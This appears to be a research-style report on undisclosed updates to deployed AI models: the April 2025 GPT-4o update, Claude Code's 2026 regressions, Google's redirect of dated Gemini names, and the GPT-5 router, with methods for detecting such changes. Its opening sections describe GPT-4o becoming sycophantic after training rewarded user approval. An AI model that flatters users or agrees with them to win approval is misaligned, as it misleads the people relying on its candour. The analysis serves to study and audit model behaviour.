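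The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison decided to believe that the old line had caused the problem unless OpenAI denied it. OpenAI later said that it hadn't, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while the company replaced the model.

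Willison wrongly attributed the flattery to the prompt, even though he had the text of both prompts, a plausible mechanism, timing that fit and a statement from an employee. He lacked a comparison in which only the prompt differed. Testing his explanation would have meant running the new snapshot with each prompt, and the earlier snapshot with the old one. If the earlier snapshot did not flatter people under the old prompt, the prompt alone could not explain the flattery.

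It is unclear whether outsiders could have run that experiment. Neowin reported on launch day that developers could not yet get the new version through the API. The Decoder wrote the next day that the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` continued to point to the newest ChatGPT model, but that may describe how the alias normally worked rather than what it did that week. OpenAI had updated the alias at the same time as ChatGPT in March. If it did so again in April, developers had a few days to test the new snapshot with their own prompts, which nobody outside the company can do now.

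Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested at the time that a prompt could not simply switch off sycophancy that fine-tuning had put into the weights. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) similarly thought that small interventions might help but a full solution would need larger changes to training. OpenAI's decision to replace the whole model is consistent with this view, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery remained under Sunday's prompt.

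### How OpenAI built the update

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. To make each update, OpenAI takes a pre-trained model and trains it further on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. How much each signal counts strongly affects how the finished model behaves.

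Teams test many small changes to this process separately, and OpenAI then combines the promising ones into a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using these ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years.

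In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked good separately but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

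An invented example makes it easier to see how harmless changes can combine into a harmful one. Say the primary signal *M* gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal *T* gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Training uses the weighted sum

*R* = (1 − *s*)*M* + *sT*,

where *s* is the weight on thumbs. With *s* = 0 the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.5. Raising *s* to 0.3 narrows its lead to 0.68 against 0.62, but it still wins. Now suppose another team makes a change that leads the primary signal to rate the flattering answer at 0.6. On its own this is also safe, since 0.8 beats 0.6. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, the candid one stays at 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery. Two teams could each run a careful test, find nothing wrong and be right about their own change.

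This is also why OpenAI could only give a tentative cause a few days later, even though it had the weights, the training data and all the logs. It knew that the new snapshot was more sycophantic than the old one, but to find out which change was responsible, it would have had to train versions with some of the changes left out. Three changes allow eight combinations, of which OpenAI already had two, the old version and the full update. Testing the rest would take six more training runs, and the post-mortem mentions further changes beyond those three. Training also involves chance, so a single run per combination might mislead.

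Kashmir Hill's investigation for the *Times* gives a more definite explanation. According to passages quoted in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, an essay on experiments at technology companies, teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and found the "culprit": training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's first, brief explanation of 30 April, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It is simpler than the explanation in the post-mortem, where several changes acted together. Neither account mentions a version retrained without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct way to choose between them.

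### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways before launch. It runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Internal experts also talk to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". The last step is a small A/B test.

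The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet built them into its launch process. The A/B test also looked good. Hill reported, citing four employees, that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested those on users. The users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

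One of the A/B test's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better feedback. The new version could therefore be expected to score well whether its answers had become more useful or only more flattering. The test correctly found that people liked the new version, but it had no good measure of whether the model was agreeing with them too much.

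Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI maintains that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's summary of the *Times* investigation contradicts this, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In the passage from Hill that the essay quotes, a member of that team recalls only that HH felt off. The accounts agree that OpenAI released the model despite a warning from testers or staff because the results from users were favourable. The company later called this the wrong decision.

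An outside researcher who scored the model's values every month could easily have missed the change as well. Suppose a candid model agrees half the time that rich people should pay more tax, whatever the user thinks. A sycophantic model agrees with that statement 80% of the time when the user wants higher taxes and 20% of the time when the user doesn't. Over equal numbers of both kinds of user, each model scores 50%. The difference appears only if the researcher states an opinion in the prompt and then reverses it. The sycophantic model's score then moves by 60 points, while the candid model's stays the same. Unlike a questionnaire that omits the user's beliefs, Timoneda's simulated users are suited to finding this kind of change because each declares a political identity.

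### Finding a test from outside

Outsiders could hardly have found HH before its launch. If a company gives a candidate model to a share *p* of accounts at random, the probability that none of *n* independent accounts receives it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, a researcher with one account has a 98% chance of missing the test. With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one gets the candidate is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 accounts.

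Even then, the researcher has to notice the difference. Suppose the old model agrees with each of 100 statements with probability 40% and the candidate with probability 45%. If one of 50 accounts is on the candidate, the average score rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Looking at accounts separately doesn't help much, because chance typically moves a single account's score by about 5 points, and about eight of the accounts on the old model would score 45% or more. Repeating the questions on the high-scoring accounts would separate the one on the candidate from those that scored high by chance, if the test lasted long enough.

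The calculation also assumes that the accounts are independent and eligible. A company may restrict a test to paying subscribers, to one country or to people with a long history of use. Fifty new free accounts opened by a university might all be ineligible.

A staged rollout can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose the old snapshot scores 40%, the new one scores 60%, and the company moves a quarter of its users to the new one on each of four days. Across a panel of accounts spread evenly over the user base, the average score on those days would be 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, which looks like a steady drift. Someone with a single account would see one jump, on whichever day the company happened to move that account.

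OpenAI's recent notices show that the model a ChatGPT user gets can depend on their account. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT's Work and Codex tools on 26 October 2026, its *ChatGPT release notes* said subscribers could use the model "as it reaches your account", and that some Plus and Pro users might see Terra in a default preset where others had GPT-6.1 Sol. Earlier that month, OpenAI had brought GPT-6 to the main chat, with one model for most paying users and another for those on the Free and Go plans. If a study reports only "ChatGPT, October 2026", readers cannot tell which of these models it measured.

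Developers still have a good reason to run such tests. People who choose a new model differ from those who don't, and a comparison of May with June also picks up everything else that changed in between. Random assignment removes both problems because it makes the two groups alike on average except for the version they receive, so a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of that version. With a million users in each group and a thumbs-up rate near 40%, chance would typically move the difference by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *Turning a big dial* makes the same point about companies with hundreds of millions of users, which can also measure effects on particular groups, but it describes the prospect as disturbing because nobody outside the companies supervises the experiments.

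For the April update, randomisation let OpenAI measure the effect of HH as a whole on the outcomes it chose to record. OpenAI could not tell from the test which component of HH produced the effect, because every user in the group given HH received all the components together.

Small trials also limit harm when a company interprets the results correctly. OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Testers would know they were using an unreleased model, but the phase would lack part of what makes an A/B test informative, because volunteers are not a random sample.

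### Confirmed tests and suspected ones

Users often accuse companies of secretly testing or weakening a model. OpenAI has confirmed two such cases. It described the April 2025 A/B test afterwards, and in early 2026 it disclosed changes to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that works through a problem before it answers. On 10 January OpenAI shortened the thinking time at two of the model's settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers, and by mistake also shortened it at the "Extended" setting. It cut the time at the "Standard" setting again on 3 February. Users learned of the changes on 4 February from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, where the company attributed its adjustments to "ongoing experiments". Users who complained in January that Extended had got worse were right, but the cause was the shorter thinking time rather than a change to the model's weights.

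The best-documented case of users suspecting a change and learning the outcome involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in spring 2026. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reported that users posted side-by-side outputs as evidence that Claude had got worse. Many suspected that Anthropic had "nerfed" it, either to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, its next frontier model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had lowered the default level of reasoning but denied those motives. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had also been setting its own amount of reasoning since February.

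A week after the Axios article, Anthropic published a longer explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company had found three separate changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it told users so in the product. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
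- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the problems that users reported. Two unrelated experiments made this harder, and one of them changed how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning, which happened to hide the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff with access to the source code needed more than a week to find the bug, so a customer with only screenshots had little chance of identifying it.

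The cause of the third problem was easier to find. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations than it had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two Claude models, and the company immediately withdrew the instruction. Deleting a line of text takes seconds, whereas removing one part of GPT-4o's training would have meant training the model again. This largely explains why Anthropic could identify the sentence responsible, while OpenAI could only list possible causes.

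Anthropic also reported that none of the three changes had affected its API, so outsiders could have compared the API with Claude Code. If Claude gave the same results through the API in April as in February, but Claude Code did worse on the same tasks, the fault was probably in the tool rather than the weights. The users were right that something had changed. Their theory about Mythos remains a suspicion, which Anthropic denies, and comparing outputs could never have proved it because outputs don't show Anthropic's motives.

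A real 2% test became public that same April, though it concerned a subscription and not a model. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, noticed that Anthropic's pricing page no longer included Claude Code in the $20 plan. The company's head of growth then wrote on X that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. Willison didn't believe the figure at first, because everyone he had talked to saw the new page. Anthropic had changed the public page for everyone by mistake. Without that mistake, about 98% of new customers would have seen no sign of the test.

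Other reports are harder to classify. In *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, published in March 2026, the developer ramoz (2026) objected to experiments in Claude Code. In response, the Hacker News commenter krisbolton defended A/B tests in general, but not one that made a model much less effective, as this one appeared to. Another commenter replied that language models were a special case because their results are already so hard to reproduce. In November 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats* collected screenshots of unusual ChatGPT answers, none of which its writer could reproduce. Either a test on a few accounts or a temporary bug could explain this. He had taken an earlier sighting for a bug.

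### The promise to announce "subtle" changes

OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem that it had not proactively announced the April update, because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Altman had posted about the update, however, and the release notes have an entry for 25 April. In that entry, OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would be "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes, but gave no indication that the model would agree with them more.

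This was an improvement on August 2024, when OpenAI announced on ChatGPT's X account that a new GPT-4o had been out "since last week", as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI said then that it would have liked to describe how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. After rolling back the April 2025 update, it committed to announcing all updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explaining the known limitations of incremental updates.

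| Change in ChatGPT | Reached users | Entry in the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions for using the image tool | By 12 May 2025 | 12 May 2025 |
| o4-mini, new snapshot | Less than a week before 6 June 2025 | 6 June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew it |
| GPT-5 Instant, responses to distress | From 3 October 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, less thinking time | 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 |
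| GPT-5.2 Instant, personality prompt | About 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, style and quality | About 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, fewer teaser phrases | About 16 March 2026 | 16 March 2026 |

OpenAI has largely kept the first commitment, as far as one can tell from its own notes. It now announces changes as small as using phrases like "You'll never believe" less often. Its descriptions are more specific than the "bug fixes and performance improvements" it joked about in August 2024.

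OpenAI clearly lapsed twice. Five weeks after the promise, it withdrew an o4-mini snapshot because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags, and the notes contain no earlier entry for the snapshot's release. A researcher who tested o4-mini in the first days of June may have measured a snapshot that OpenAI disclosed only when withdrawing it. The other lapse was the 25-day delay over thinking time. We know about both only because OpenAI eventually wrote about them, so we can't tell from the notes how many changes it never mentioned.

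The notes cover limitations less well. They list some for a voice update in June 2025, but none for the small text-model updates in the table. Those entries describe what OpenAI meant to improve, in phrases such as "more measured and grounded in tone", without figures or example answers from before and after. Such a description would omit a side effect like the sycophancy of April 2025 unless OpenAI already knew about it.

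Still, dated release notes can help researchers trace a change in behaviour to its cause. Suppose a value score for GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT moves between 15 January and 15 February 2026. The notes list two possible causes, the new personality prompt of 22 January and the model update of 10 February. OpenAI described the prompt as a change to ChatGPT's default personality, and applied the model update to the API as well. A researcher who had also asked the model the same questions through the API, with their own fixed system prompt, could compare the two series of scores. A shift in ChatGPT alone in late January would point to the prompt, and a shift in both around 10 February would point to the update.

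## Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025: a dated name that pointed to a newer model

From 4 April 2025, developers paid to use `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, a preview of Google's strongest model. On 6 May, a week after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, Google released a newer snapshot, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and began using it to answer requests for the March name.

### The last paragraph of a launch post

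Google did announce the redirect. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) is mostly about how well the new version could code, but near the end Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, mentioned that the 03-25 version "now points to" the new one and that existing users need not do anything. Google's changelog has an entry for the same day.

Willison (2025) quoted Kilpatrick's sentence on 6 May in a blog post also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, so Google can't have added it later. He found the sentence only after rushing out a new release of his software to support the May name. He disliked that a model name with a clear date in it could suddenly start pointing to a new model.

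The main protest was *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum by a developer with the username H_Express. H_Express complained that the March name had "suddenly and silently" started pointing to the newer model.

Google announced the change in two places on the day it happened, so "silently" is only partly fair. But it gave no advance notice, and programs that kept sending the March name got no error. In June, a developer who had received an email about the May version's retirement asked what would happen to 03-25, which their team was still using. A reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) said that 03-25 had been gone for weeks.

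### What users found in the responses

The redirect was visible in the full API output. A developer posted an example in H_Express's thread, in which the request used the March name but the model version field in the response was `models/gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`.

The same response helps explain why some apps had stopped working. The prompt was 8,920 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word) and the total was 17,112, so the model had used 8,192 tokens. Another participant said this was exactly the API's default output limit. The developer thought the May version had used all of them on its hidden reasoning. Raising the limit to about 32,000 tokens got the other participant's software working again.

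A paying customer who posted in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* had been getting unusable, cut-off answers for a week and had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code. The response included the May version's name, but the customer had assumed this was an error that affected only them.

Google had released the March model under two names, the paid preview and a free experimental version called `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`. Kilpatrick had written only "03-25", which could mean either. On 7 May a user of the free name saw that the `modelVersion` field still contained the March date and guessed that Google had temporarily switched off the redirect. A reply in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) explained that Google had redirected only the paid name. For a few days, free users could still call the March model through the Gemini API, while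 paying customers who requested it got the May model. Google then paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand.

Users' impressions of quality are harder to interpret. One participant in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* noticed much worse answers in the Gemini app before learning of the update, and described this as a completely blinded test. News of the update therefore could not have influenced the user's judgement. But the user had no answer from the March version to the same task, so the answers may have been worse because the task was harder.

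Another participant compared the free March name with the paid name on Rust programming tasks and got disappointing results from the paid name. The next morning the participant repeated the test with the temperature at 0.5 and got very good results from the paid name, so the verdict on the May version had depended on this sampling setting.

### The comparison with a fixed seed

Google also offers Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Responses there still gave the March version's name, but Google controlled that label, so a later post in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* compared the outputs returned under different model names on Vertex.

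They set the temperature to 0 so that the software would always take the most likely next token. They also fixed the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that any remaining random choices would come out the same. They then compared the text, the log probabilities and the token counts.

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gave a token. If two models both answer "No", one with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.80, the text is the same but the log probabilities are −0.105 and −0.223. Gemini's responses also include a count of the tokens used for reasoning, which can reveal another difference that the text doesn't show.

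The developers reported that `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` and `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` gave completely different results on Vertex. The paid and free March names gave identical results. They concluded that Vertex still ran the March model under its own name, and advised others to move their apps to Vertex.

The identical results are the stronger evidence, because two different models rarely produce the same long answer by chance. Suppose two snapshots, given the same preceding text, choose the same next token 95% of the time. The probability that they agree throughout a 200-token answer is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Matching log probabilities make a coincidence even less likely.

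Differing results are weaker evidence because a model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Small differences in calculation between servers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Suppose that, because of this, a snapshot reproduces its own answer only 30% of the time. An exact match is then more than 8,000 times (0.3 ÷ 0.000035) as likely if two names share a snapshot as if they don't. A mismatch is nearly certain with different snapshots, but it also happens 70% of the time with the same one, so it is only about 1.4 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as likely if the snapshots differ.

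A mismatch is stronger evidence of different snapshots if testers first measure how often one name reproduces its own answers. If it does so 99 times in 100, a mismatch between two names is about 100 times as likely if they point to different snapshots as if they point to the same one. The match between the two March names was a partial check of this kind, because it showed that Vertex could return identical results when the model was the same.

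The match doesn't prove that both names led to the original March model, because both could have led to some other snapshot. Outputs saved before 6 May would have settled this, but the forum post doesn't mention any. The conclusion is plausible, and the free name's `modelVersion` on the Gemini API supports it, but the post also leaves out the prompts, the number of runs and the raw results, and nobody has reviewed it.

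Testers can't repeat the comparison in this form on some newer models. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature a customer sets, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### A published figure that nobody could correct

Aider, a programming tool, has a public leaderboard that shows how well models solve coding tasks and how much each run costs. Its developers tested the March version on 12 April and reported a cost of $6.32. On 7 May, the day after the redirect, they withdrew that figure in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 benchmark cost* (2025).

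They had found two faults in litellm, the software package that connected Aider to the models. Litellm listed the model's output at a tenth of the correct price and left reasoning tokens out of its counts. Either fault could have made the reported cost too low.

Aider's developers had recorded which version of their code produced the result, so they could run that version again. When they entered an absurdly high price in Aider's own price list, the reported cost rose, so Aider had been using its own list, which was correct, and litellm's wrong price had made no difference. The missing reasoning tokens were the main cause.

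To get the true cost, they needed to rerun the benchmark on the March model, but they wrote that this was impossible because the model was no longer available. Running it on the May version cost about $37, nearly six times the withdrawn figure. That amount can't be used as the March model's cost, because the May version may have reasoned at greater length, as many forum users complained.

Aider's mistake was already more than three weeks old at the time of the redirect, but the redirect kept Aider from correcting it. Aider's users had received the repaired token count on 5 May, one day before the March model disappeared from the Gemini API. If the forum's test was right, Aider could still have measured the cost through Vertex, which Aider's software supports.

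The redirect may also have put a wrong label on a published score. A participant in H_Express's thread pointed to a benchmark of how well models recall long works of fiction, on which the March model had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. They said that the paid March name and the May name now had nearly identical scores, while the free March name still had a much higher one. If this forum claim is right, the most likely explanation is that someone ran the paid March name after 6 May and so measured the May version twice. The dates of the runs would confirm or refute this explanation.

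In a study of values, the same mistake would hide a real change. Suppose the March snapshot agrees with 40% of a set of political statements and the May snapshot with 48%. A researcher who called both names through the Gemini API in late May would get about 48% from each and conclude that the update had not changed the model's political answers. The researcher could have caught the mistake by checking the `modelVersion` field.

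One complaint was about how the model handled sensitive subjects. Techzine reported that a developer named Darcy wanted Google to restore consent-based settings that had let his app work with sensitive content. In his forum thread, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, another user linked the problem to the redirect.

The link is plausible, but Google could have produced the same effect by changing its safety filters. If Vertex still had both snapshots, Darcy could have sent each the same prompts with the same settings. A refusal from the May snapshot alone would have pointed to the new model, and refusals from both would have pointed to the filters.

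### What a date in a name promises

Forum users who defended Google pointed out that the model was labeled a "preview". Google had documented that preview models could change or disappear without notice. A user called synapse_tej argued that the March version had never been stable, and that it was established practice for previews to end up pointing to newer-dated ones.

H_Express accepted that previews could change, but objected that Google's documentation did not mention dated names. OpenAI and Anthropic had taught developers to expect a dated name to refer to a fixed snapshot, and the date would have no purpose if "03-25" could mean a model from 6 May. H_Express also argued that researchers can't just wait for stable models, which often lag months behind the best previews.

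The two sides also disagreed about precedent. H_Express claimed that Google had redirected undated names to other models before, but never a dated one. The earlier redirects in Google's changelog are of undated names, such as `gemini-1.5-pro-latest` in September 2024. This is consistent with the claim, but the changelog is too incomplete to prove it.

Google had good grounds to withdraw the March model because it was labelled a "preview". The label is a weaker justification for redirecting requests to another model, because Google could have let them fail. One developer in the thread would have preferred failed requests, since an app that goes down is easier to diagnose than one that starts behaving differently. The redirect did spare other customers an outage, at the same price, if their software worked with the May version.

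H_Express had asked Google to restore the March model or, if it couldn't, to promise that dated names would always point to the same model and that only names labelled "latest" would switch to newer ones. About eight days after the complaint, Google replied that it had heard the feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" and that this would "be taken into account moving forward". It did not restore the model or commit to a rule in that reply.

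### The redirect of the May version

In early June, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) set 19 June as the retirement date for the May version and recommended a new preview, 06-05. Several developers replied that 06-05 did worse on their tasks. One wrote that switching would mean rerunning multiple baselines, at a cost of thousands of dollars. Google then agreed to delay the retirement.

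On 17 June, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) told customers in *Gemini 2.5* that the May version would be "turned off" after the 19th. Instead, on 26 June, Google redirected requests for it to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`, which they said was unchanged from 06-05. Google also redirected requests for the March name, which had now led to three different models less than three months after its release.

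| Gemini API, 2025 | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` | `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April to 5 May | March version | Not yet released | March version |
| 6 May to 25 June | May version | May version | March version, until Google paused free access |
| From 26 June | Stable release | Stable release | Shut down |
| From 2 December, as announced in November | Shut down | Shut down | Shut down |

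Some users reported a change in the May version, but their reports varied in reliability. *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* said that its answers seemed worse and now resembled those of the stable release. A reply confirmed that Google had redirected the name. But another user had sensed "a subtle shift" on 19 June, a week before the recorded redirect. Google had originally planned to retire the version on 19 June, so the user may have been looking for a change and mistaken ordinary variation for one. Google could also have made a change it did not record.

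In its changelog entry for 5 June, Google says it will redirect the May version to `gemini-2.5-pro` on 26 June. But on 17 June Google was still giving 19 June as the last day, so it probably rewrote the older entry after the delay. Researchers who use the changelog to date a change should save copies of it, since an entry's wording may be newer than its date.

Google has handled retired previews inconsistently since then. On 10 March 2026 it announced that it would shut down `gemini-2.5-flash-lite-preview-09-2025` three weeks later, and it recorded the shutdown on 31 March without mentioning a redirect. That month it also redirected `gemini-3-pro-preview` to a newer model, and in October it did the same with stable names. Under Google Cloud's policy, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

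Google has also left dates out of the names of its main Gemini 3 previews, such as `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. Such a name can't contain a false date, but developers also can't tell from it which snapshot they are supposed to get.

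## The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered several models at once, whereas each Gemini name on Google's API referred to one model at a time. A router chose one of the GPT-5 models for each message, so anyone who studied "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" was measuring the router's choices along with the models. OpenAI could change those choices without changing any model.

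### The models and the router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, which covers the models' abilities and safety, describes a fast model that answers most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The reasoning model was the forerunner of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both models also have smaller versions, which take over when a user reaches a usage limit.

| Job in ChatGPT | OpenAI's label | Successor to |
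|---|---|---|
| Most questions | `gpt-5-main` | GPT-4o |
| Most questions, after the usage limit | `gpt-5-main-mini` | GPT-4o-mini |
| Harder problems | `gpt-5-thinking` | o3 |
| Harder problems, after the usage limit | `gpt-5-thinking-mini` | o4-mini |

The router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Researchers often give such instructions. In 2023, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step, and the instruction went to the snapshot they had named. In a routed product, the same instruction may change which model answers, so a different answer could be due to the wording or to the change of model.

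OpenAI said it continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct in real use. The router may therefore treat the same message differently in November than it did in August, even if the models behind it haven't changed.

This training also gives users some influence over the mix of models. If people often switch to the fast model after getting blunt answers from the reasoning model, a router trained on that behaviour could learn to send the reasoning model fewer messages like theirs. ChatGPT would then become more agreeable on average. This could have a similar effect to the thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's training, but without changing either model's weights. Training on correctness may counteract this, but outsiders don't know how much each signal counts.

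Changes to the router are also hard to date. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce all updates to ChatGPT's models, but a router that is trained continuously has no obvious release date. OpenAI's release notes from September 2025 to October 2026 cover which users get automatic switching and which models it can switch them to, but have no entry for a retrained router.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the GPT models, argues that OpenAI deliberately presents GPT-5 in a way that makes it unclear what counts as the model. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, its wording is confusing. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described GPT-5.5 Instant as both a fast model and "a single auto-switching system".

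Developers could avoid the router by using the API. At launch, the system card listed the reasoning model and two smaller versions of it as directly available there. A researcher who surveyed one of these knew which model had answered, but a different model answered most questions in ChatGPT.

### Complaints and the return of manual choice

Before GPT-5, paying users chose from a long menu of models. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman called this menu a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing. OpenAI's launch notes show that paying subscribers could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, but could no longer choose GPT-4o and other older models.

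Users protested within days. Some had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and many people blamed the router for poor answers. When an answer was poor that week, the router might have sent a hard question to the fast model, or the right model might have answered badly. The routing also had a fault, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

The experts Goldman interviewed disagreed about the cause. William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, thought the main problem was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and that the combined answer then contradicted itself. He could not confirm this, and OpenAI's description mentions only choosing a model, not combining answers. Nobody could tell from an answer alone which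 explanation was right, because the answer did not name its model.

OpenAI soon let users see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that users could leave the choice to the router in Auto mode or pick the fast or reasoning model themselves. Altman expected most users to want Auto. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

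A researcher could use the label to estimate how often the router picks each model for a particular questionnaire. If 40 of 400 answers in Auto mode are labelled with the reasoning model, that model's share is about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points. The estimate applies only to those questions on that account.

The appearance of an answer is a less reliable guide to which model wrote it. According to OpenAI's June 2026 help page, when Instant switched to Thinking, ChatGPT might not display any reasoning if the model had reasoned only briefly, so an answer without visible reasoning could still have come from the reasoning model.

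### Convenience and cost

OpenAI's main argument for routing was convenience. When it introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said the router meant most users would not need to choose a model. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models is also easier to maintain, because a company can upgrade one without disturbing the others. Critics objected that users had lost control over which model they got and could not rely on the router to choose well.

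Many also suspected that OpenAI was sending expensive requests to cheap models. Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which argued that sending users to mini models lowers the cost of serving them, but the newsletter doubts that the firm described GPT-5 correctly. A company could also save money by continuing to use an older model for questions whose answers rarely change. Paying customers had some reason for suspicion, because OpenAI had at first sharply cut their reasoning allowance. It later raised the allowance to 3,000 messages a week and switched users who reached that limit to the mini version.

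Whether a router saves money depends on which models people would have used without it. Someone who used to choose o3 for everything costs less to serve if the router sends half of their messages to the fast model, but a user on the free plan who never chose a reasoning model costs more once the router starts choosing one for them.

This second effect appeared among free users. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, free users' use of reasoning models rose from less than 1% to 7% after the router arrived. It is unclear whether these are percentages of messages or of people who used a reasoning model at least once. If they are percentages of people, the share of messages was probably smaller.

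On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select Thinking. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The news summary reports that the router had hurt the number of daily users because people preferred fast answers, while OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice". These explanations are compatible, since reasoning is both slower and more expensive.

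The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, described the removal as quiet and said it affected hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI did announce it, in the last paragraph of a long entry about GPT-5.2. Google had similarly mentioned its Gemini redirect near the end of a launch post.

### How the choice moved back to users

Over the following nine months OpenAI also took the router away from its Plus and Pro subscribers.

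| Date | Automatic switching from the fast model to reasoning |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Part of GPT-5 in ChatGPT on free and paid plans |
| 12 November 2025 | Continues as "GPT-5.1 Auto" |
| 11 December 2025 | Ends for Free and Go |
| 17 March 2026 | Becomes a setting, "Auto-switch to Thinking", in the paid plans' model menu |
| 10 June 2026 | Plus and Pro users can let Instant switch to "Medium", the new name for standard thinking |
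| 14 September 2026 | Ends for Plus and Pro, except for safety reasons |

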